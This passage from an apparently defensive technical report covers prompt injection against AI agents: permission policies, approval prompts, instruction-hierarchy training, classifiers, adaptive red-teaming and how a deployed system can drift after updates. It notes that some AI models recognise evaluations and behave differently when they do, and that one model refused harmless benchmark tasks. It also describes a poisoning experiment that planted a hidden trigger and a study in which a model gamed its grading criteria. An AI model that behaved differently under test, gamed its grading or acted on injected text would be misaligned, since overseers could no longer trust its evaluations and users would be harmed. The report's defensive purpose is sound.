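| DRIFT | 30.0% / 36.7% | 0.8% / 1.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. Progent, which had lost little usefulness on AgentDojo, lost most of it here. The researchers explain that it had difficulty assigning permissions accurately among more than 30 tools, and that its errors accumulated until it blocked almost everything the agent needed.

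These results probably overstate how much such defences hinder agents in ordinary use. The researchers told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so a user could not unblock a task by approving one more step. The AI models tested are old, and the benchmark includes only tasks that a fixed plan cannot complete. The benchmark's lead author also led the work on DRIFT, which performed best of the three. CaMeL's score of zero is more informative than the exact ranking because it follows from CaMeL's design.

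Xiang and colleagues would have an AI model judge some policy updates, because no simple program can tell whether a new web service is relevant to a task. To reduce attackers' influence, they would give the model a structured description of the proposed change, such as "install package X in order to run the example", rather than the raw issue, and would let it only accept or reject the change.

This removes most, but not all, of the attacker's opportunities for persuasion. An attacker can still choose the package's name, and a malicious package with a plausible name looks just like a useful one in the description. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in a case close to the running example, in which a developer asks an agent to look into a GitHub issue and propose a fix. The issue's steps for reproducing the bug include a command that downloads and runs a script. Running the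 script may be what the task requires, or it may steal the project's secrets. The researchers aim to make such attacks harder rather than to prevent every one.

### Asking the user

Both Progent and DRIFT can refer doubtful cases to a person. Some questions do need a person's answer. For example, Xiang and colleagues point out that even a perfect AI model could not determine what a particular user means by "urgent". But with approval prompts, people usually have to judge whether a command is safe, and they do this badly.

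Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

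An automated check that uses an AI model to classify each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the check and the testers would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product that contains this check and published the study to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers also had none of their own code or credentials at risk, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. The decline over a session is easier to believe because it agrees with other research. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and may not understand the requests they are shown.

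Even an attentive user may not have enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Of those, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved an uninformative prompt. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Because the study started from reports of trouble, it cannot show how often approval prevents harm.

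People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they evidently read them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they supervise the work as a whole.

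This favours designs that rarely ask for approval. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo experiments, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed it. A developer may properly consider two such requests in an afternoon, but probably not a hundred. Even so, the reviewer who stopped every attack on Progent was examining policies in an experiment, and the paid testers' results are a better guide to what happens when approval becomes routine.

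### Which tasks have writable policies

How much of a policy a developer can write in advance depends on how much the request leaves to material the agent has not yet read. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into three categories on this basis. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details. A parameter-open request gives the action but leaves some details to outside material, and an action-open request leaves the action itself to that material. The categories apply to the documentation agent as follows.

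| Request | Category | What the developer can write beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| "Change the version number on the installation page to 3.2" | Fully specified | The exact edit |
| "Correct the page named in issue 745" | Parameter-open | Permission to draft a change to one page in the documentation folder |
| "Do whatever this week's issues ask" | Action-open | Only limits that apply to every task |

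A standard attack on an undefended agent based on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 43% to 64% in the other two categories. The defences Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% in every category. However, for many action-open tasks they permitted only tools that read data, which prevents the agent from making changes the user wanted as well as any the attacker wanted.

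Whether a developer can write the policy in advance depends on the surrounding system as well as the request. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by flexibility, from those with a workflow fixed by the developer and a known set of tools to those that choose their own steps and can use any tool. A developer can write a policy in an hour for an agent that reads the same list and drafts the same page every night. If the agent debugs unfamiliar code with whatever tools it finds, the developer cannot list the actions that the policy should cover.

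The developer can write some rules in advance because they do not depend on the task. No request to the documentation agent requires it to read the cloud credentials or delete the project's history, so the developer can forbid both from the start. Progent supports this with general policies that it applies before the task's own policy, which cannot override their refusals. These rules do not determine whether the agent may install a package to test an example, because doing so is harmless for some issues and disastrous for others.

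A developer can reduce such cases by splitting the work into two runs. In the first, the agent reads the week's issues without permission to change anything and proposes a list of pages and corrections. The developer deletes the items that look wrong, and the remaining list becomes the policy for the second run, in which the agent may make only those edits. This turns an action-open request into a series of fully specified ones, and the developer makes one decision instead of dozens. The method works for correcting pages but not for debugging, where the agent has to make one change before anyone can tell what the next one should be.

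## Can the AI model be made reliable enough, and can tests show it?

While an agent is debugging, no policy can block every harmful action without also blocking some that the agent needs, so part of its security depends on whether its AI model ignores hostile text. Developers can train the model to resist such text (often called hardening) or add classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. Both methods have improved greatly, and the best results from 2026 are strong enough that a developer might ask whether much else is still needed.

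### Training an AI model to rank its instructions

An AI model reads everything as one stream of text, but developers can mark each part with its source and train the AI model to give some sources priority. At OpenAI, instructions from the AI model's provider outrank those from an application's developer, which outrank the user's. Anything a tool returns comes last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define this ranking precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source *i*, counting from the highest rank down. Then

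- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, otherwise

In words, the AI model follows a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with everything above it, and otherwise ignores it.

The documentation agent receives an issue as tool output, which has the lowest rank. If the developer has forbidden the agent to disclose secrets, that rule overrides a request in an issue for the cloud credentials. But a malicious installation command presented as a correction conflicts with no rule, because the developer asked for corrections, so even an AI model that ranked its instructions perfectly could publish it.

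Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on tasks with simple high-priority rules, such as never revealing a PIN. A short program checked whether each response obeyed the rule, while a second AI model kept writing new messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break it. Some tasks only looked forbidden, so GPT-5-Mini could not earn its reward by refusing everything. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the trained model, offering bounties for successful attacks and letting them revise their attempts as often as they liked.

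| Version attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The monitor is the same AI model, used a second time to check each response. Training did little harm to the model's other abilities. Its scores in science and mathematics held steady, though the share of its answers judged better than those of an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. The gain is real, and it came against people who could adapt. However, guarding a PIN in a conversation is much simpler than working through a repository full of text written by strangers.

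### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Classifiers have mostly been used against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden information out of an AI model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a written description of what is harmful and what is permitted.

In January 2026, Anthropic announced a successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system judges each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A check that needs very little computation runs on every exchange, reading the AI model's internal activity as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block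 the answer.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. The red-teamers found one after 30 hours of work, and no attack got answers to all eight.

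That result is impressive, but the improvement over older systems is less certain than it looks. The new system had 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. If the true rate had not changed, 198,000 attempts would turn up one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. The results also depend on who attacks the system. Participants in the bounty programme also found no attack that answered all eight questions on an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

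False alarms were rare. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 version. Much of the drop probably came from tuning, because the older design flagged only 0.073% when the researchers retuned it. A chatbot's users would hardly notice one refusal in 2,000, but the same rate would disrupt an agent more, because one task can take hundreds of exchanges. If a filter for injected instructions wrongly stopped 0.05% of exchanges, independently of each other, it would interrupt about 10% of tasks that took 200 exchanges.

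Anthropic already uses safeguards of this general kind to decide whom to sell to. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same AI model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so the company offers it to everyone, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

### The best scores against prompt injection

Developers now also publish test results for prompt injection, often from tests by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and its later *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report results for two Claude models, and VentureBeat reports them for a third. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's tests. The tests differ, so the rows below are not a ranking.

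| AI model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 1 / 10 / 100 attempts | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, after 1 / 200 attempts, without safeguards | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, after 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by the user | 0.05% |
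| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, had scored 5.5% on that last test. Progress has continued since. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust AI model yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark, and OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

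A model's resistance to attack depends heavily on how it is used. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding, but it failed in most cases when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker could keep trying. The documentation agent's developer therefore needs results for an agent with the same tools and sources, because a score for the model alone is only a rough guide.

### What a clean test supports

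Suppose the developer tries 3,000 hostile issues on the documentation agent and none succeeds. If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit:

(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

When a test of *n* tries produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. That limit is about 1.5% for the 200 coding attempts on Opus 4.6. For the 129 browser scenarios on Opus 5, it is about 2.3% of scenarios like those tested, so the result does not show that the problem is solved.

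If attacks succeed at the limit of 0.1% per try, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. An agent could therefore pass 3,000 tests without a single failure and still probably be defeated within the next 1,000 attacks.

All this assumes that attempts are independent, which is inconsistent with the published scores. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, probably because some targets were compromised within a few attempts while others resisted nearly every attempt. A developer benefits if their agent is one of the hard targets, but they can't tell from the average whether it is, and attackers can choose the easy targets.

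They also choose the wording. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of the test made up of text *x*, and *p*(*x*) the chance that *x* succeeds. The test estimates the average,

Σ *q*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

whereas an attacker looks for the text with the largest *p*(*x*) and then sends only that. If one wording in 10,000 always works and the others never do, the average is 0.01%, but whoever finds that wording succeeds every time. An average over a test set therefore puts no limit on what an attacker can achieve.

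### When the attackers adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

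Two defences that reword what the AI model reads let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but both let through over 95% of adapted attacks. Against a defence that trains the AI model to resist injections, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96%. Of the four detectors tested, which are classifiers that look for hostile text, three missed adapted attacks more than 90% of the time and the fourth missed them 71% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, an automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

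These results cast more doubt on the original tests than on the idea of hardening. A developer who had relied on the original scores would have been badly misled. But Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources and tested only whether a defence would break, so the figures do not show what resources a real attacker would need. They accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. The 12 defences also did not include the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI built in 2026.

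Guo and colleagues found something similar with their own AI model. After training, it resisted every attack in one of OpenAI's fixed sets of prompt injections, up from 44%, so that set could no longer reveal any weakness. They then froze the AI model and trained an attacker against it on their rule-following tasks. The attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. Adding the monitor slowed the climb considerably, although the same monitor had seemed hardly worth using in fixed tests. Fixed tests can also lead a developer to remove a layer that would help against a persistent attacker.

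Gray Swan has also tested AI models against human attackers who could adapt, in a public competition organised with several AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 AI models in 41 scenarios, including some with coding agents working in real open-source repositories. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

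For every AI model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. If the participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes should have become rarer as the competition went on. The steady success rate is a discouraging sign for defenders who hope to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can find new ones. However, the organisers did not patch anything between attempts and added new scenarios partway through.

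An attack success rate depends on the attackers as much as on the AI model. The rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition counts the early tries of novices along with those of a few very skilled participants. On Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks, 4.7% of first attempts succeeded against the same Claude Opus 4.5, over nine times the competition's rate. It is therefore too strong to call the competition's results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, as Dziemian and colleagues do on the grounds that participants could see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker normally would.

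Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition with current AI models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, along with a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents. The main weakness of a fixed benchmark is that its attacks become outdated, and repeating the competition avoids this.

*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence for diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of adding one word after another. At each refinement, the system forces the sensitive parts of a tool call, such as the recipient of a message, to match a policy for the task. When the researchers supplied correct policies, no adaptive attack succeeded. Clever wording doesn't help the attacker because enforcement doesn't depend on judging whether a text is hostile. The defence does still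 depend on a correct policy, and when an AI model chose the policies, the researchers had to trade some security against usefulness.

### Ordinary software had this problem too

Testing can establish only moderate reliability. Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that confirming the levels demanded of software in aircraft and similar systems would take an impossible amount of testing. A common target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* approximation, supporting that with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

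Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who has watched a program run for *t* hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. By the same reasoning, if the documentation agent has handled 3,000 issues safely, the developer should give it about an even chance of handling the next 3,000 safely, provided they are the same kind of issues.

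Combining several moderately reliable components, such as a hardened AI model and a classifier, can make a system more reliable, but the gain depends on how independently they fail, as it does with an agent and its guard. Butler and Finelli examined this for separate versions of the same program written by different teams, and concluded that experiments could not justify assuming independence at the reliability required.

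Combining components that work differently seems to help. Cunningham and colleagues found that their check on the AI model's internal activity agreed less closely with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other, and that combining the two kinds stopped the most attacks. They measured this on past attacks, though, and both kinds may fail together more often when an attacker searches for a text that defeats both.

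The number of tests required is less of an obstacle for an agent than it was for aircraft. Software can generate hostile issues and test the agent on them day and night, so three million tests may be feasible where three billion hours were not. But the 1993 calculations assume that test inputs resemble those the program will meet in use, and testers cannot get a representative sample of future attacks, however much they spend. An aircraft's software may encounter a rare combination of sensor readings once in a billion hours because such readings occur by chance, but an attacker who discovers an equally rare text can immediately send it to every project that uses the same agent.

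### Tests that the AI model recognises

A test is also informative only if the AI model behaves the same way in use. In 2025, Anthropic did not report full results from one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests placed the AI model in extreme situations meant to elicit blackmail or worse, and in many cases it wrote that it was probably being tested. In a passage quoted in Willison (2025), the company said it expected that the AI model had often recognised the tests without mentioning it, and that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

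Newer AI models still have this problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 recognises tests and reasons about how it will be graded at significant rates, and that it does not always say so. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tells readers to interpret the alignment results in light of similar findings, and adds that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

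An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the developer's 3,000 hostile issues as tests and is especially careful with those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. In practice, the developer cannot make this correction, because the AI model doesn't always reveal what it has recognised and so nobody knows the true percentage.

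A benchmark may also make an AI model seem less useful than it is. In the evaluation of CaMeL, Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test.

Attacking agents in actual use, as in the bounty described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, reduces the problem because the surroundings are real. Measuring false alarms on real traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues did, also helps. Neither removes the problem, because a bounty hunter's planted issue may still look more like a test than a patient attacker's would, and real attackers do not report their successes.

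### One layer or the only barrier

For some harms, a developer has little protection beyond the AI model's reliability. A monitor that checks file names cannot tell whether an installation command is malicious, so the developer relies on the AI model and whoever reads the drafts to catch it. A measured attack success rate is useful here. If strangers plant 1,000 hostile issues a year and 0.1% of them produce a false correction, the maintainer gets about one bad draft a year and can still reject it or repair the page afterwards. If attackers who adapt succeeded ten times as often, the maintainer would face about ten bad drafts a year, which would be unpleasant but manageable.

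The same 0.1% attack success rate would be unacceptable for the only protection on the cloud credentials. A single success is enough to lose them, editing a page cannot undo the loss, and 1,000 independent tries would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the true rate were ten times the estimate, a success would be nearly certain. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes much the same distinction.

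Limiting how often anyone can try to get past the single barrier, for example by allowing each account only a few issues a week, helps against people who experiment on the project itself. But if anyone can buy access to the AI model, an attacker can set up a similar agent, practise on it in private for as long as necessary, and send the developer only the attack that worked.

The cost of finding a vulnerability in practice is also uncertain. At $100 an hour, a rate made up for illustration, finding the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's new classifiers took about $3,000 of one red-teamer's time, while the hours of all the red-teamers together would cost over $170,000. A lucky attacker would spend roughly the lower amount, but a company that hires many people to search has to pay for all their hours.

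Nobody can list a debugging agent's actions beforehand, but it can still work in a disposable virtual machine that holds no secrets and can reach only what the work requires. Hardening then determines how often the developer has to discard the machine or reject a change, and a rough estimate of that rate is enough for planning. Moving credentials out of the agent's reach protects them more than any further improvement in the 0.1%.

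## Does assurance survive when the system changes?

Test results describe the agent the developer tested, which may differ from the one running a month later. Aviation has much less of this problem. Engineers design an aircraft's control system to a precise specification and gather evidence that it is safe, and the safety argument then changes little until the next design change or certification. Lee and colleagues point out that such safety cases assume the owner can freeze the approved configuration. That assumption fails for an application built on a vendor's AI model if the vendor can change the model without notice.

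Software can fail unexpectedly even when nobody changes it. Ratasich, Khalid and colleagues (2018), in *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention a bug in the Boeing 787 that could shut down its generators after 248 days of uninterrupted power. They want systems to stay dependable through changes in their surroundings, their uses and their technology. An aircraft goes through such changes over decades, but the documentation agent can go through all three in an afternoon, when strangers file new issues, the developer asks for a new kind of page and the vendor updates the AI model.

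### What can change and who finds out

| What changes | Who controls it | Does the developer find out? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model's weights (the numbers that training sets) | The vendor, or the developer if they train the model further | Yes for their own training, otherwise only if the vendor announces it |
| The version the supplier serves, including compression and serving software | The company that hosts the AI model | Often not |
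| Prompts | The developer, plus the vendor or host for any instructions they add | Only for their own |
| Memory | The agent, which writes notes as it works | Only by reading the notes |
| Tools | Whoever operates each tool | Often not |
| Data | Anyone who can write an issue, a web page or a package | No |
| Other agents | Their operators | Only if an agreement requires it |

Developers usually reach an AI model through an endpoint, an address to which their software sends text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts far outside their usual range. They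 found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

Nineteen OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, so a provider can evidently keep its service stable. Almost all the suspected changes were in models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new serving software, so some of the changes may have been harmless.

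Instructions that a supplier adds can change too. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts for xAI's chatbot Grok reached users of X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

For tools, the evidence of unannounced change is stronger. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the whole public registry for the Model Context Protocol, which listed 21,643 tool servers. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently, changing a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes were presumably ordinary edits. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed them. The registry keeps no record of tool definitions,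 the descriptions that an AI model reads, so the census does not cover changes to those.

Keeping a tool at the same version does not guarantee that it behaves the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 59 tools from 16 published servers responded to a set of queries, and repeated the queries over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although their version numbers stayed the same. Repeating queries detects a tool that starts giving different answers, but not one that gives the same answers while secretly copying what it receives.

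*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that developers who save time by rechecking only the tools that have changed most often miss too many changes in the others. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text approved and also checking every tool at regular intervals.

### How far security behaviour shifts

An update matters for security only if it changes how the system behaves under attack. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tested for such changes by giving AI models a secret key, telling them to keep it confidential, and making 1,000 attempts to extract it from each dated version. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) ran an automated search for successful attacks on successive generations of Google's Gemma models.

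An agent can also change while its AI model stays the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save notes from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested whether an agent would write harmful code after it had revised its own coding workflow.

Further training changes the AI model itself. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers trained models on 100 harmless examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with the models' safety training.

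| Change | AI model | Attacks that succeeded: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| New dated version | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.6% / 16.1% |
| New dated version | GPT-4 | 9.6% / 8.1% |
| New generation | Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 | 19.0% / 33.7% |
| New generation | Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | 33.7% / 12.3% |
| Memory of harmless web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% / 23% |
| Memory of harmless web tasks | GPT-4o | 37% / 50% |
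| Workflow revised by the agent | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.4% / 83.1% |
| Training on 100 harmless examples | Models given extra safety training | 0% / over 52% |

The tests differ, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable between rows. Most of the AI models are old, and most of the attacks were harmful requests rather than instructions hidden in something the agent reads. Only the secret-key test closely resembles the threat to the documentation agent's credentials. The Gemma comparison used three runs per model, which its researchers consider enough to suggest a direction but not to establish one. Still, updates made some results better and others worse, so a developer cannot assume that a newer version is at least as safe. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that newer generations generally did better against prompt injection, but not by enough to rely on.

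The Gemma results also show that developers need to search for new attacks after an update, because rerunning old tests only checks whether old weaknesses have returned. Attacks found against one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A developer who moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and replayed stored attacks would have seen almost all of them fail, even though a new search succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2.

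The effect of memory is the hardest to notice because it occurs without anyone updating the system. It appeared in all seven AI models that Zhao and colleagues tested. To check whether longer prompts alone could explain it, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and attack success on the web tasks stayed close to its original level. They attribute the effect to notes from successful tasks describing how to get things done but rarely when to refuse. Saving refusals as well reduced the harm but made the agents refuse some harmless requests. If the documentation agent saves notes after every successful edit, months of accumulated notes could make it more likely to act on a bad instruction.

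Such drift does not always occur. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found that training an AI model on insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions. The same code had little effect when they presented it as educational, and some models, such as Qwen 2.5, were relatively unaffected.

### Two data sets that are safe only apart

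A vendor that tests each new set of training data separately and combines the sets that pass can still create a back door. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) gives an example. The researchers told a small AI model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German, and a second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

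Extra training time does not explain this, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for equally long still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the AI model has to work out what the odd behaviour goes with. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, and training tends to credit the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the behaviour that the AI model picks up:

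share = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely they resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the share is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%.

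A test more obviously relevant to safety used examples of an AI model gaming its grading criteria under a prompt that asked it to do so. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure was 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at about 4.5%, so testing with only ordinary prompts would have missed the change.

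The result refutes the general rule that a combination is safe if each part passed its own test. It does not show how often the rule fails in commercial training, because the language experiments used two small AI models and data the researchers built for the purpose, and some earlier studies found that clean data weakens the effect of poisoned data.

### Keeping an argument up to date

In continuous assurance, people maintain the argument for a system's security for as long as the system runs. They record what each claim assumes, watch for signs that an assumption has failed, withdraw the claims that depended on it and gather new evidence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly recommends treating every update to an AI model as a security event.

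*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes software to organise this work. Each claim in an assurance case is labelled with its evidence, the condition to monitor and the estimated cost of replacing the evidence. The software reopens a claim if a monitor detects a violation or if confidence in the claim falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. After an update, it sorts the reopened claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then prioritise them by cost and importance, and decide whether each needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review.

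The sorting matters because a team that reopens everything after every update will soon stop doing it. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite findings that people maintain most safety cases by hand, at high cost and with many errors, and that existing methods tend to overestimate a change's impact.

Dykstra uses the term "evidence linkage" for the ability to trace claims to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. He also measures how well maintenance works by "invalidation latency", the time the system takes to detect that a change has undermined a claim. Auditors can measure both by changing a tool's permissions or a prompt, for example, and seeing which claims the system reopens and how long it takes.

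### A new tool on Monday

Suppose the developer gives the documentation agent a package-search tool on Monday so that it can check package names in installation instructions. Another organisation runs the tool on its own computers. The agent sends the tool a query and receives descriptions of matching packages. The developer's security team re-evaluates the agent on Thursday.

| Claim before Monday | What it rests on | Status once the agent has the tool |
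|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open the credentials file | The reference monitor refuses every request for it | Valid |
| The agent cannot delete the project's history | The reference monitor refuses the operation | Valid |
| The agent can write only to drafts | The reference monitor refuses other writes | Valid |
| Nothing the agent has read reaches an outsider before a maintainer approves it | The agent has no outside connection | Invalid |
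| Fewer than about 0.1% of hostile issues mislead the agent | 3,000 tests with the old set of tools | Uncertain |

The three valid claims still hold because they depend only on the monitor, not on what the AI model requests. The developer must confirm that the agent can reach the new tool only through the monitor and that the tool itself cannot access the project's files, but an engineer can check both in minutes.

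The claim about outsiders is now false, because the tool's operator sees every query and the agent can include anything it has read in a query. No number of successful tests on Thursday can make the claim true again. The developer could have the monitor accept only queries that match a fixed list of package names, but would then have to make a narrower claim, because the agent's choice of name can still reveal a little information.

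The test result may no longer hold. The tool's description and answers could contain hostile instructions. On Thursday, the team repeats the tests with the tool connected, adds hostile package descriptions and updates the figure.

If the software flags the affected claims as soon as the developer adds the tool, the invalidation latency is a few seconds, even though the new evidence takes three days. The developer can then keep the tool switched off until Thursday. If nobody notices the problem before the re-evaluation, the latency is three days, and the agent runs for that whole time on the basis of a false claim. At 1,000 hostile issues a year, about eight would arrive in those three days.

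This is the easy case because the developer made the change. If the operator later rewrites the tool's description, the latency depends on how often somebody compares the current description with the approved one.

### A fallback that engineers can verify

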